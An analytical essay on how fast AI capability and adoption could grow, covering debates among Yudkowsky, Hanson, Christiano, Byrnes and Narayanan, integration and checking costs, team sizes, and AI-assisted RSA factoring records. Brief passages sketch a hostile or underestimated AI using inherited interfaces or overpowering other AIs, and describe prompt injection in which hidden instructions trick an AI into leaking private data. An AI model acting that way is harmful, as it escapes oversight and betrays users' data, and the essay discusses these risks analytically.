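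Yudkowsky pointed again to the chimpanzee, which has perhaps 95% of our brain design but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano had already argued that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers do try to make AI useful and so should make steadier progress at that. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the one relevant case and then assuming that progress would be smooth. He thought AI researchers might also find a small change with huge effects. Hanson attributes most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans to culture. All three accounts fit a single event that nobody observed, so it can't support much confidence in any of them.

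Copying an AI can magnify a jump in capability that has already happened, but it's hard to see how it could cause one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* rejects the argument that the amount of intelligence in the world might leap overnight because developers who have built one AGI can run a million copies. It calls this argument "deployment scaling". Almost every product costs a lot to develop and much less to copy. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but each of those computers already has a slightly worse one. Similarly, if a million copies of a new AI replace a million copies of one that was 90% as good, the total rises by about 11%.

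The group also studied how often technologies jump, measuring each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equaled. It had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and knew of several other likely ones. It found none of the arguments for treating AI as an exception convincing, though it considers the question open.

A new audio player uses the same files and speakers as the old one, and a new AI model can often take over its predecessor's passwords, databases and customers. Gradual deployment makes each improvement less of a shock, but it also leaves interfaces in place for later models. If one version turned out to be much more capable than its developers realised, it could use those interfaces without years of integration work.

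Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, with exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Christiano's argument implies that if an ingredient such as faster thinking or more copies is an easy way to improve AI, developers will use it early to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, so it won't cause a jump later. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every ingredient, because smooth progress requires some bottleneck that is slow to remove. The bottleneck must let an AI do impressive things but still keep it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes can't see what that would be for a brain-like system. If researchers got stuck, they could turn to about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

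This is a fair demand, but Byrnes makes it harder to meet by assuming that his system needs very little computing power. If it needed a lot, the supply of chips could be the bottleneck. In July 2026 he added that the long run of improvements in LLM algorithms, to the extent that it is real, comes from features that a brain-like AI wouldn't share, such as LLMs' dependence on data and computing power. So gradual progress in LLMs is weak evidence against his forecast, and his argument gives little reason to expect LLMs to improve suddenly.

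Byrnes also doubts that gradual deployment would protect anyone. Christiano suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up the opportunities that a hostile one might exploit, for example by securing computers before anyone hacks them. Byrnes imagines mediocre AGIs spreading around the world for five years before somebody builds an enormously better one, which could still outbid or crush them all. He argues that adding a few intermediate stages wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be big enough for the new AI to do this.

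### Real-world experience as a bottleneck

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that the need for experience in real organisations may be what slows AI development, at least for useful work. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages of AI development and adoption that people often conflate, using programming as an example. First, researchers invent a method, such as the LLM. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Finally, people adapt their habits and institutions, which might mean software personalised for each user. Rapid progress in the first stage doesn't guarantee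 rapid progress in the others, and Narayanan expects the whole process to take decades.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss what holds back the later stages. Narayanan thinks an AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers always having to write special rules for them, but it will often have to learn by doing real tasks for real organisations, where mistakes are expensive. He thinks this explains why AI research tools, whose bad reports are only a nuisance, work better than shopping agents, whose bad purchases cost the user money. On this view, most of the many contributors an AI needs are customers who put up with its mistakes.

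Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether an AI could instead learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulations. After 10 million practice runs on video games, it might need only 10,000 examples of a real job instead of 10 million. The firm in the billing example sends 2,000 invoices a month, so it would need more than 400 years to supply 10 million examples but only five months to supply 10,000. A thousand such firms pooling their data could supply 10 million in five months, but someone would first have to connect the AI to all of them. The speed limit therefore depends heavily on how well skills transfer, and Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his thesis.

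Cotra then asked about a case in which a few engineers built an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell because it checked everything three times. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He had seen no evidence that more computing power alone could make agents that reliable in April 2025. Such a demonstration would show that reliability doesn't require millions of customers. It wouldn't give the team access to anyone else's systems, although an agent that can plan a wedding already deals with outside businesses.

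Cotra also doubted that reliability has to come from long practice. An AI may be unreliable mainly because it is bad at noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. If developers brought those abilities up to human level, the AI might become reliable at many kinds of work at about the same time. Narayanan replied that he thought slow improvement was most likely but not logically necessary.

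He also said that a general personal assistant would be "a big shift" if it worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026 and people like him would want to use it. He would significantly change his assessment if developers overcame all the half-dozen known barriers within one or two years, even for one application. That period ends in April 2027, counting from the conversation.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want people to judge their thesis by one product at a time. In their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they noted a surge of interest in the essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 and thought it strange that disappointment with one model should change anyone's outlook. They also wrote that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them, which is a good reason to hold Narayanan to the tests he gave Cotra. The debate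 was still going in May 2026, when *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. Another 2026 essay, *ai is not normal technology*, attributes the thesis's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which its writer admits to sharing, but while that may explain the popularity, it has no bearing on whether the thesis is right.

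Cotra's most serious objection is that the thesis is about when AI will have spread everywhere, whereas a disaster requires it to advance far enough in only one place. AI may take decades to reach the last law firm or hospital, because the most cautious users and the strictest regulators set the pace, but someone using it illegally won't wait for approval. Narayanan accepts that AI could worsen some dangers, above all pandemics, but would deal with them mainly through defences such as screening orders for the materials needed to make a virus. He also thinks the early spread of weak AIs would give people practice in defending themselves before strong ones arrive.

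Cotra worries most about AI companies that put nearly all their effort into using AI for AI research and sell just enough to keep investors interested. Very few organisations would then need to adopt AI before it became extremely capable. Narayanan thinks this unlikely, because he expects much of the learning to require deployment. But he said he would substantially change his views if records from inside the companies showed AI systems quickly gaining broad authority, for example to lead teams, decide what to buy and move large sums of money.

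## The view that AI will do most of the integration work itself

Narayanan expects AI to spread slowly because organisations have so much to do before they can rely on it. Many AI researchers agree that this work is necessary but expect AI to do most of it. This view is common among people who expect today's language models to lead to AGI. Byrnes, who disagrees with them, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

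Most integration work is thinking. To automate the billing in the earlier example, somebody has to match the columns of one database to those of another, write code to join them and test it on last year's invoices. A person could do all of this at a desk, so an AGI could do virtually all of it. AI already does a little of this work. *AI 121 Part 1*, a news digest from June 2025, quotes Anthropic on an agent that tested a faulty connection to a piece of software and rewrote the instructions for using it. Later agents using the new instructions finished their tasks in 40% less time.

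Other parts of integration depend on people's decisions rather than on cognitive work. A manager has to issue a password, an auditor has to accept the AI's entries, and somebody has to take responsibility for a wrong tax return. An AI can ask for these things, but it can't grant them to itself, however clever it is. How fast AI could integrate itself therefore depends largely on how long people take to make these decisions.

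### Why firms might wait for a better model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4, then a leading model, to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. A month later, the same employee would be quite useful. Aschenbrenner thought models could become that useful if they could absorb a company's background material, work on one problem for weeks, and use a computer as people do. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could take on as it would a human recruit.

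Weaker models need a lot of tedious work, which Aschenbrenner called "schlep", because firms have to change their routines and build software around the models' weaknesses. He thought this might well take longer than improving the models. If so, firms would still be integrating the older models when the remote worker arrived, and the economic value of AI would jump, which he called a "sonic boom" effect.

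A simple model from *Agent economics* (2026) helps to explain why so much early integration work could go to waste. In the model, an agent's chance of finishing a job falls by half each time the job gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life:

chance of success = 0.5^(length of job ÷ half-life)

An agent with a half-life of five hours finishes a 20-hour job only one time in 16. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, it works an average of 320 hours for each success. A firm can cut this to 40 hours by dividing the job into four five-hour stages and checking each one before the next begins, since each stage takes two attempts on average. But somebody has to design the stages and the checks. An agent with a half-life of 100 hours would finish the whole job in a single attempt 87% of the time, so the firm would hardly need the stages and checks.

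Aschenbrenner didn't claim that firms would put off integration on purpose, but they might have good reason to. Suppose that integrating today's model costs *X* and saves *B* a month, that a better model makes the work obsolete after *T* months of use, and that the work saves *S* when the firm comes to integrate the better model. Then:

gain from integrating now = *B* × *T* + *S* − *X*

Say it takes 24 person-months to connect an AI to a firm's billing system, and this saves the work of two clerks. If a better model arrives after eight months and can't reuse any of the work, the firm has spent 24 person-months to save 16 and would have done better to wait. If the better model takes only 2 person-months to set up and saves the work of four clerks, it saves that much labor in two weeks. A thousand firms in this position would wait and then adopt the new model at about the same time, and economic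 statistics would show very little until then.

If waiting would let a rival with cheaper billing win customers worth more than 8 person-months of work, the firm should do the integration now, even though it will soon be obsolete. Those customers may stay with the rival long after the better model comes out.

Waiting can also be a mistake if much of the work carries over. Perhaps half of the 24 person-months goes on moving discounts out of emails and into a database. If the better model needs that database too, *S* is 12 and integrating now gains 4 person-months. But if the better model can work directly from the messy emails and takes only 2 person-months to set up, the earlier work can save at most those 2, so integrating now still loses at least 6. The case for waiting therefore depends on the next model being easy to integrate, which is what the sceptics doubt.

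Firms also differ, and those with a lot to gain or simple systems will integrate AI early. If each new model is only slightly easier to integrate than the last, adoption would be spread over years. A sudden jump in adoption, or "sonic boom", would require integration to become easy enough for many kinds of firm at once. An AI remote worker that is equally easy to hire everywhere might make that happen.

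### Learning a restaurant

Greenblatt thought it made little difference to the speed of takeoff whether AIs do the integration work or, as Byrnes expects, nobody has to. Either way, the AI goes through some process that makes it able to do the job. It might learn at work or train on exercises that other AIs have written. In Greenblatt's view, the speed of takeoff depends on whether that process is quick and cheap.

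Byrnes gave the example of running a restaurant. He expects people who favour LLMs to suggest collecting the emails and files of successful restaurant owners, or building a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. No human owner has learned to run a restaurant that way, and the records may not exist. Greenblatt thought an AGI probably wouldn't need such help with a restaurant. On harder tasks, he thought humans would benefit from purpose-built practice material too, especially if whatever one person learned could be passed on to everyone else automatically.

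Byrnes accepted that if this kind of development were always about as quick, cheap and feasible as human learning, the difference wouldn't matter much for takeoff. Greenblatt seems right about jobs where AIs can easily produce practice material. Byrnes's distinction matters more for unwritten knowledge like the furniture foreman's, which no simulation will contain.

### The cost of checking

The need for human labour could also fall abruptly. A commenter on Byrnes's essay quoted a June 2025 post on X in which a user called AndreTI argued that, as a model improves, the human labour a task requires falls smoothly towards the amount needed to check the AI's work. It then stays near that level for a long time, because somebody still has to check everything. Once the model is reliable enough to go unchecked, the labour required drops almost to zero.

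Suppose a person needs *H* minutes to do a task and *R* minutes to check an AI's draft, and the draft is good enough with probability *p*. If the person redoes every failed draft from scratch, then:

human time per task = *R* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study that compared AI models with industry experts on real work tasks, supplies realistic numbers. An expert took 404 minutes over a task and a grader took 109 minutes to assess the result, according to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which uses the grading time as a stand-in for checking time. With those figures, the formula gives:

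| Drafts that are good enough | Human minutes per task | Times faster than by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 311 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 149 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 113 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 109 | 3.7 |

Even a perfect model can't make the work more than 3.7 times faster while a person spends 109 minutes checking each draft. For OpenAI's GPT-5, *Counting the Bandages* calculates a speedup of only 1.12 times if experts get one draft per task and redo the failures from scratch, or 1.39 times if they let the model keep trying. If fixing failures took no time, the speedup could reach 3.56 times. OpenAI's announced figure of 100 times counted only the model's working time.

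The firm should stop checking when doing so reduces the expected human work per task. If an uncaught mistake takes *L* minutes to fix, the expected work without checking is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Suppose *L* is 10,000 minutes, or about a month's work. At 98% reliability, the firm should check, because a task takes 117 minutes of human work with checking and an expected 200 without it. At 99%, those figures fall to 113 and 100, so the firm should stop checking, which removes nearly two hours of routine human work per task.

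However, the drop comes at a different point for each kind of task. If a mistake wastes a million minutes, or about eight person-years, checking saves time until the model makes fewer than about one mistake in 9,000 tasks. Each kind of task might therefore have a sudden drop while the economy as a whole changes gradually. These calculations assume that checkers catch every mistake. Real checkers miss some, which makes checking less worthwhile, so the drop comes earlier.

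Firms may also stop checking too early because they count only the damage they have to pay for. If other people bear four fifths of the damage from that 10,000-minute mistake, the firm will save money by giving up checks once the model is about 93% reliable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge make automation cheaper, while checking gets more expensive because experts are scarce and results can take a long time to come in. It similarly predicts that economic pressure will push companies to deploy unchecked AI, with hidden risks building up, rather than wait for people to catch up. In that case, the drop would come before the AI was safe to leave alone.

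Human attention is already a constraint for some users. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (2026), Willison describes setting four coding agents to work on four problems and being "wiped out for the day" by about 11 am, despite his 25 years as a software engineer.

Machines can do some of the checking, though. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, recalls a chip-design team that didn't review code by default and instead had about 1,000 computers running tests day and night for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if you can tell which 10% is wrong. Simple consistency checks help but can't catch everything. Software can confirm that an invoice adds up and matches the goods that left the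 warehouse, but it can't detect that a salesperson promised 5% off over the phone. Where automatic checks improve gradually, *R* falls gradually too, instead of dropping suddenly.

Before the drop, AI may create work for people. In *Transcript: ‘We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount’*, the media and software company Every describes a great deal of automation and "way more human work". One company of enthusiasts is weak evidence, but the same could happen elsewhere while people still have to direct and check the AI. Holden Karnofsky expects AI to transform the world, but he accepts in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* that automating "almost everything" could have far less impact than automating everything. He thinks the effects he expects would require the tasks left to people to be few and limited.

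### What cleverness can't supply

Defenders of this view argue that firms already know how to give newcomers access to their systems. Every new employee gets an account, a manager and limited permissions. An AI that uses ordinary software through the same screens as employees could go through the same procedure, so the firm would make one hiring decision instead of running a separate project for every interface.

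But firms have a reason to be more careful with an AI than with a recruit. *AI 121 Part 1* quotes Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to material from untrusted sources, and the ability to send information out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email and trick an AI with all three into handing over the data. A billing AI needs all three, because it reads the accounts, opens customers' emails and sends out invoices. Smarter models may get better at spotting tricks, so part of this problem is cognitive after all. But Willison considers a defence that stops 95% of attacks a failure, since attackers can keep trying.

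Liability can keep people checking even when the expected benefit no longer justifies the effort. Anand explains in *Retire the verify button* that SR 11-7, guidance issued by US bank regulators in April 2011, called for people other than a model's developers to validate every quantitative model before a bank used it, and for the bank to monitor it afterwards. A more accurate model doesn't remove that duty. Defenders can answer that software could do most of the validation, with a named person in charge, and Anand reports a forecast that the need for human validation will fall in this way over a few years. That person must still be willing to take the blame, and MIT Sloan advises companies to expand automation only as fast as they can trust it.

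Secrecy causes a different kind of delay, because a firm may not want an outside company's AI to read its prices or designs. The firm could run a model on its own computers, but then whatever the model learned would stay there, and the next firm would have to teach its own copy from the beginning.

Defenders of this view mostly concede that physical work will take longer to automate, but they expect the delay to be short. *The Autofac Era* forecasts that AI will be able to automate almost all physical labour one or two years after mental labour, with the gap caused by organised resistance from workers and the time it takes to build robots. Aschenbrenner also allowed that robotics might take longer, and that regulation or public choice could slow AI's spread in medicine and law. He thought none of this would matter for long once AI could automate AI research, because the automated researchers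 would solve the remaining problems. That is plausible for robot design but much less so for medical regulation, because a regulator can postpone a decision however good the AI is.

Sceptics also object that firms need the lessons they learn from integrating AI early. A firm that waited for the remote worker would have nobody experienced in supervising an AI, and it might not know which of its odd arrangements with customers mattered. Defenders can reply that a late adopter will learn from the firms that went first, or use an AI already trained in its trade. This reply works only if some firms go first and don't keep what they learn to themselves.

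Even then, firms may find it easiest to adopt an AI remote worker where it changes the least. According to Gwern's *‘tech economics’ directory*, existing companies are so thoroughly built around human workers that they have to rethink how they operate before they can fully exploit automation. A firm could quickly adopt an AI that fits into a clerk's job because it wouldn't need to do that rethinking first. But its billing department would still be designed for clerks, with approvals that wait for a person to be available.

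## How many people it takes to build a leading system

The claim that a few people could build an AI is the easiest of the four to check, because developers have often published the names of the people who worked on a model.

AlexNet, the image-recognition program usually treated as the start of the current AI boom, had three authors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs. OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and its successor in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The Chinese company DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024, and Google released a report on Gemini 2.5 in 2025.

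| System | Year | People listed | Published figures for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | two gaming graphics cards for about six days |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | eight data-centre GPUs for three and a half days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | about 3 × 10²³ operations |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 280 | over $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 200 | $5.6 million for the final run |
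| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | more than 3,000 | none |

The number of names grew about a thousandfold in 13 years. A team the size of GPT-4's would take less than six weeks to use up the 30 person-years that Byrnes allows for the final stage. DeepSeek is the exception to the trend, but its $5.6 million covers only the rental value of the chips during the final run, not salaries or any of the earlier research and experiments.

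Author lists are a rough measure of team size because they count someone who spent a week on a model the same as someone who spent two years. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 includes people who worked on legal questions and publicity, and DeepSeek's includes data annotators and compliance staff. But the lists usually omit the outside experts who write training examples, although Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, puts the industry's spending on their work at billions of dollars a year. The number of people credited with each kind of work is more informative. The report on Google's PaLM 2 credited 18 people with the data, more than with the model's design but fewer than with the computing infrastructure.

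### Ideas, builders and suppliers

People who argue about whether "a few developers" could build an AGI may be counting those who had the key idea, those who built the system, or those who supplied the chips, data and money.

Very few people came up with the key idea behind LLMs. A footnote in the transformer paper credits one of its eight authors, Jakob Uszkoreit, with proposing to replace the older type of network with "self-attention", a way for a model to weigh every word in a passage against every other. Those eight and the three researchers who had introduced attention into translation programs in 2014 make about a dozen people. If the people behind the key idea are the right ones to count, Yudkowsky was right about team size.

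Hundreds or thousands of people built each leading model. Including suppliers makes the total far larger, because the companies that design and manufacture AI chips together employ tens of thousands of people, and millions more wrote the text the models learned from. Hanson was right that leading systems would need large groups of people.

Which count matters depends on the concern. Secrecy depends mostly on the number of builders, because three people can keep quiet about a project much more easily than 280 can. The number of ideas still missing affects how suddenly a breakthrough could come. A project is easier for a government to stop if it depends on a few big suppliers, who can refuse to sell it chips. A team can therefore be small enough to keep a secret and still depend on suppliers who could cut it off.

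### Small labs and the cost of catching up

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a fairly small team can build a leading system. In the company's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 performed close to the leading closed models of the time. But the team started with plenty of hardware, because its parent company, a hedge fund, had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips. It could also draw on seven years of published research, since the model was a refined transformer.

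Mistral 7B, the first model from the French company Mistral, had 18 authors when it came out in 2023. It beat a Meta model almost twice its size, though it was never near the frontier. Several of the 18 had previously worked on Meta's Llama models, so the team brought experience that a much larger organisation had paid for.

Open-weight models, which are trained models anyone can download, make small teams even more productive. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several downloaded models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own reasoning model, R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics without R1's expensive training. Anyone with the examples and a modest number of chips could have done the same.

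Matching a capability that someone else has already reached also gets cheaper every year. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates that the computing needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, found a factor of about three.

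Suppose a model takes $100 million of computing to train. Two years later, with chip prices unchanged, matching it would cost about $11 million if the yearly factor is 3, $390,000 if it is 16 and $28,000 if it is 60. The high figures are shaky, though. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that they depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a big improvement.

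Even the low rate helps small teams a lot if AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability. The first team to reach that level may have thousands of members, but a team that reaches it four years later would need only about an eightieth of the computing. If the danger instead comes from being far ahead of everyone else, catching up with less computing doesn't help, because the leaders will have moved on by then.

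### Two factoring records

In September 2026 two people each set a record that would once have taken a large team. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a public number, and researchers test its strength on a published list of such numbers. In 1993 and 1994 about 600 people contributed computing over the internet to factor a 129-digit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that by 2020 a research team had factored a 250-digit number, using tens of thousands of machines for a few months.

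Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, factored a 260-digit number on 3 September. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a 270-digit number on 19 September. In *RSA-896* (2026), Weis gives its two prime factors and says he factored it "with Claude".

kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, summarises Lu's account of the first record. Lu used a known method, the general number field sieve, which collects billions of numerical relationships and then combines them to find the factors. The starting point was CADO-NFS, free software that a team at the French institute INRIA in Nancy had developed. Devin agents helped Lu to move the slow parts onto GPUs, tune the settings and organise the work. Collecting the relationships became about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known methods. The whole computation still took about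 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000, over roughly two weeks.

Weis's computation was larger. It took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running around the clock. At Lu's prices that would cost over $900,000. Weis didn't have to rent the GPUs, because they were idle, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Weis also used Claude to adapt existing software. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the result to coordinating computing capacity, not to a new algorithm.

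AI agents greatly reduced the number of builders, but the project still relied on ideas mathematicians had developed decades earlier, the French team's software, and chips owned by companies. Factoring also suits this way of working unusually well, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying two numbers, so Lu and Weis needed nobody to judge whether the agents had succeeded. There is no comparably quick way to check whether a new AI is generally intelligent, let alone safe.

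Outsiders also learned very little at first about how Lu had done it. Scientific American guessed in an early report that Lu had tried random primes, and relayed Lu's claim, perhaps a joke, to have used only "good old paper and pencil". Outsiders learned the real method only when Lu chose to publish it, six days after the result.

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

One or two people with AI agents can now do a lot with known methods. Whether they could find new methods depends on how progress happens, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scores their predictions and puts Hanson slightly ahead.

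Yudkowsky does better on two topics. He dismissed Cyc, an attempt to build intelligence by typing in facts by hand, which Hanson had thought promising, and he expected AI to arrive before copies of human brains. Hanson does better on whether AI projects would be able to use each other's knowledge and improvements, and on the importance of computing power. The point about computing power matters most for small teams. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while better algorithms gave a 44-fold gain over the same period, by one estimate.

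Some of the essay's readers disagreed with its scoring. One argued that the real shortage had been researchers' time. In this reader's view, people in 2008 who received the recipe for a small GPT model could have built or bought the hardware and had the model working within a year, but if they had received today's computers without the recipe, they would have needed many years to reach GPT-3. The reader added that if Hanson were right, the best models would belong to whoever could spend the most on chips, but in practice any technology company with the right experts could usually find enough money.

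The essay's author replied that none of AlexNet's main components were new. It succeeded because its developers ran old methods on GPUs, which let them train a much larger network. The author also asked what important AI had ever worked without a lot of computing. The transformer isn't a good example, because although it needed only eight GPUs, those would have amounted to a supercomputer in 2008. The thought experiment also assumes that somebody already has the recipe, which people found by running experiments that earlier computers couldn't have handled.

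People also disagreed about whether progress came from a few large ideas or many small ones. The essay favours many small ones, partly because Altman described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. One reader replied that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of hacks, which people remove as they come to understand it better. This reader expected somebody to match GPT-4 within two or three years using very simple code, with at most two real insights beyond GPT-3.

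Yudkowsky's and Hanson's positions are compatible, as the essayist partly conceded in reply. An AI can end up with a simple design even if it took hundreds of people to find it. In that case, Yudkowsky's view better describes the finished design, and Hanson's better describes the search for it. A small team could easily copy such a design but would struggle to find it first.

Since then, one large idea has clearly mattered: reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to these models. But developers make reasoning models by further training an existing LLM, so the idea was most useful to those who had already paid for one.

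### How much the small improvements add up to

Byrnes's 2026 post on algorithmic progress supplies some numbers for this argument. It draws on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's main innovations from models and measured the effect. At small scale, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

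Most of the missing improvement came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, the transformer is *N* times as efficient as its predecessor at the training scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Someone who only trained bigger transformers over those seven years would appear to have made a tenfold algorithmic advance, although the algorithm hadn't changed.

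Byrnes thinks that all other improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 together give a factor of perhaps ten. The biggest is "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each word, and it gives a factor of two or three. Gundlach and colleagues tested five others, which together give less than 1.5. Byrnes allows a factor of two for everything they left out, so the total is at most 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9.

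The comparison between GPT-2 and nanochat fits this account. Nanochat is about 600 times cheaper to train. Byrnes tentatively divides that saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. Better data is the largest factor and takes the most human labour.

Byrnes applies these numbers to a future type of AI. If people working on a new approach quickly get close to the best possible efficiency, a small team that finds the approach needn't wait for thousands of others to refine it. If all the refinements together improve efficiency only tenfold, a team without them pays ten times as much for computing. That would be ruinous for a $100 million training run, but many companies could afford it for the brain-like system that Byrnes expects, which might cost a few hundred thousand dollars to train.

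This is a reasonable argument, but LLMs are only one example, and Byrnes describes himself as far from an expert on training them. He also excludes changes that he doesn't think people can measure as efficiency, such as the training behind reasoning models. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that these changes count because they let a small model match a much larger one that lacks them. If they are included, the improvements since 2018 would total well over a factor of ten.

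The results of Gundlach and colleagues are awkward for both sides of the 2008 debate. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's article about the paper, suggests that growth in computing, rather than a long series of small innovations, may be driving what looks like algorithmic progress. That counts against Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of little insights. But it doesn't help a small team either, because an idea whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive on a few GPUs. The team could discover an architecture as important as the transformer and abandon it after testing it on the hardware it had.

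### When AI writes the code

AI agents now write much of the code that developers used to write. If coding takes up half of a developer's time and agents do all of it instantly, the developer gets twice as much done, and 140 people could do the work of 280. To cut GPT-4's team to ten, AI would have to take over about 96% of the work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results.

Agents have been weaker at experimenting than at coding. Lawrence, who wrote factoring software with OpenAI's agent Codex, found it a "tremendous productivity boost" and excellent at spotting small errors. But it was reluctant to run experiments beyond checking whether its code worked, and Lawrence had to keep asking it for data. Newer agents may need less prompting, but it is hard to tell how much less. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, noted in July that AI's contributions to AI research are difficult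 to compare with human effort and that people mostly report the successes. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of help from AI.

If AI agents continue to replace developers, computing power will increasingly replace headcount as the limit on building a leading system. The agents run on chips, so a company that needs fewer staff will need more hardware. They also propose experiments, which take computing power to run. A team of ten people with 10,000 agents would need the hardware of a large company.

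The small team most likely to build a leading system may therefore be one inside a large company, like Lu and Weis. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or roughly 320 GPU-years, to train DeepSeek-V3. Weis used 30 GPU-years in ten days. At that rate, idle hardware could supply enough computing for DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about three and a half months, ignoring differences between the chips.

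## How the cost of integration grows

A few people inside a large company might manage to train a leading model on idle chips, but it wouldn't be connected to anything. Whether they could connect it themselves depends on how the work grows as they add connections. If the hundredth connection takes as much work as the first, doubling the staff doubles the number of connections. But if every new connection disturbs the old ones, the work can become too much for any team that stays the same size.

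### Why the garage program is cheap

Software engineers met this problem long before AI. The classic account is *The Mythical Man-Month* by Brooks (1975), who managed OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM computers in the 1960s. Brooks starts with a kind of story that newspapers often printed, in which two programmers in a converted garage write a program that beats the best efforts of large teams. He found such stories believable because industrial teams reportedly produced only about 1,000 statements of code per programmer per year. He therefore asked why companies hadn't replaced all their teams with pairs in garages.

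Brooks answered that the pair in the garage makes a program that works when they run it on their own machine. To turn it into a product that other people can run, repair and extend, somebody has to make it accept a wider range of data, test it at the edges of that range and write the manual. Brooks estimated that the product costs at least three times as much as the working program. Making the program part of a larger system is a separate job, which he estimated also multiplies the cost by at least three. Its inputs and outputs have to fit exact definitions, it has to stay within its share of memory and computer time, and somebody has to test it with the other parts in all the expected combinations. A program that is both a product and part of a system therefore costs at least 3 × 3 = 9 times as much as the original program.

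Brooks's factor of nine is one manager's rule of thumb, but it gives a rough idea of how much more work a working service takes than a demonstration. A proof-of-concept AGI is a garage program in Brooks's sense, even if 3,000 people built it. If two people spend four months getting it to do one firm's billing while they watch, a version that others can rely on would take six person-years in total, rather than eight person-months.

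Multiplying the cost of every program by nine doesn't make a hundred programs cost more than a hundred times as much as one. The total cost grows faster than the number of programs only if the parts or the people interfere with each other.

### People who have to talk to each other

If everyone on a project of *n* people may need to coordinate with everyone else, the number of channels between them is:

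channels = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

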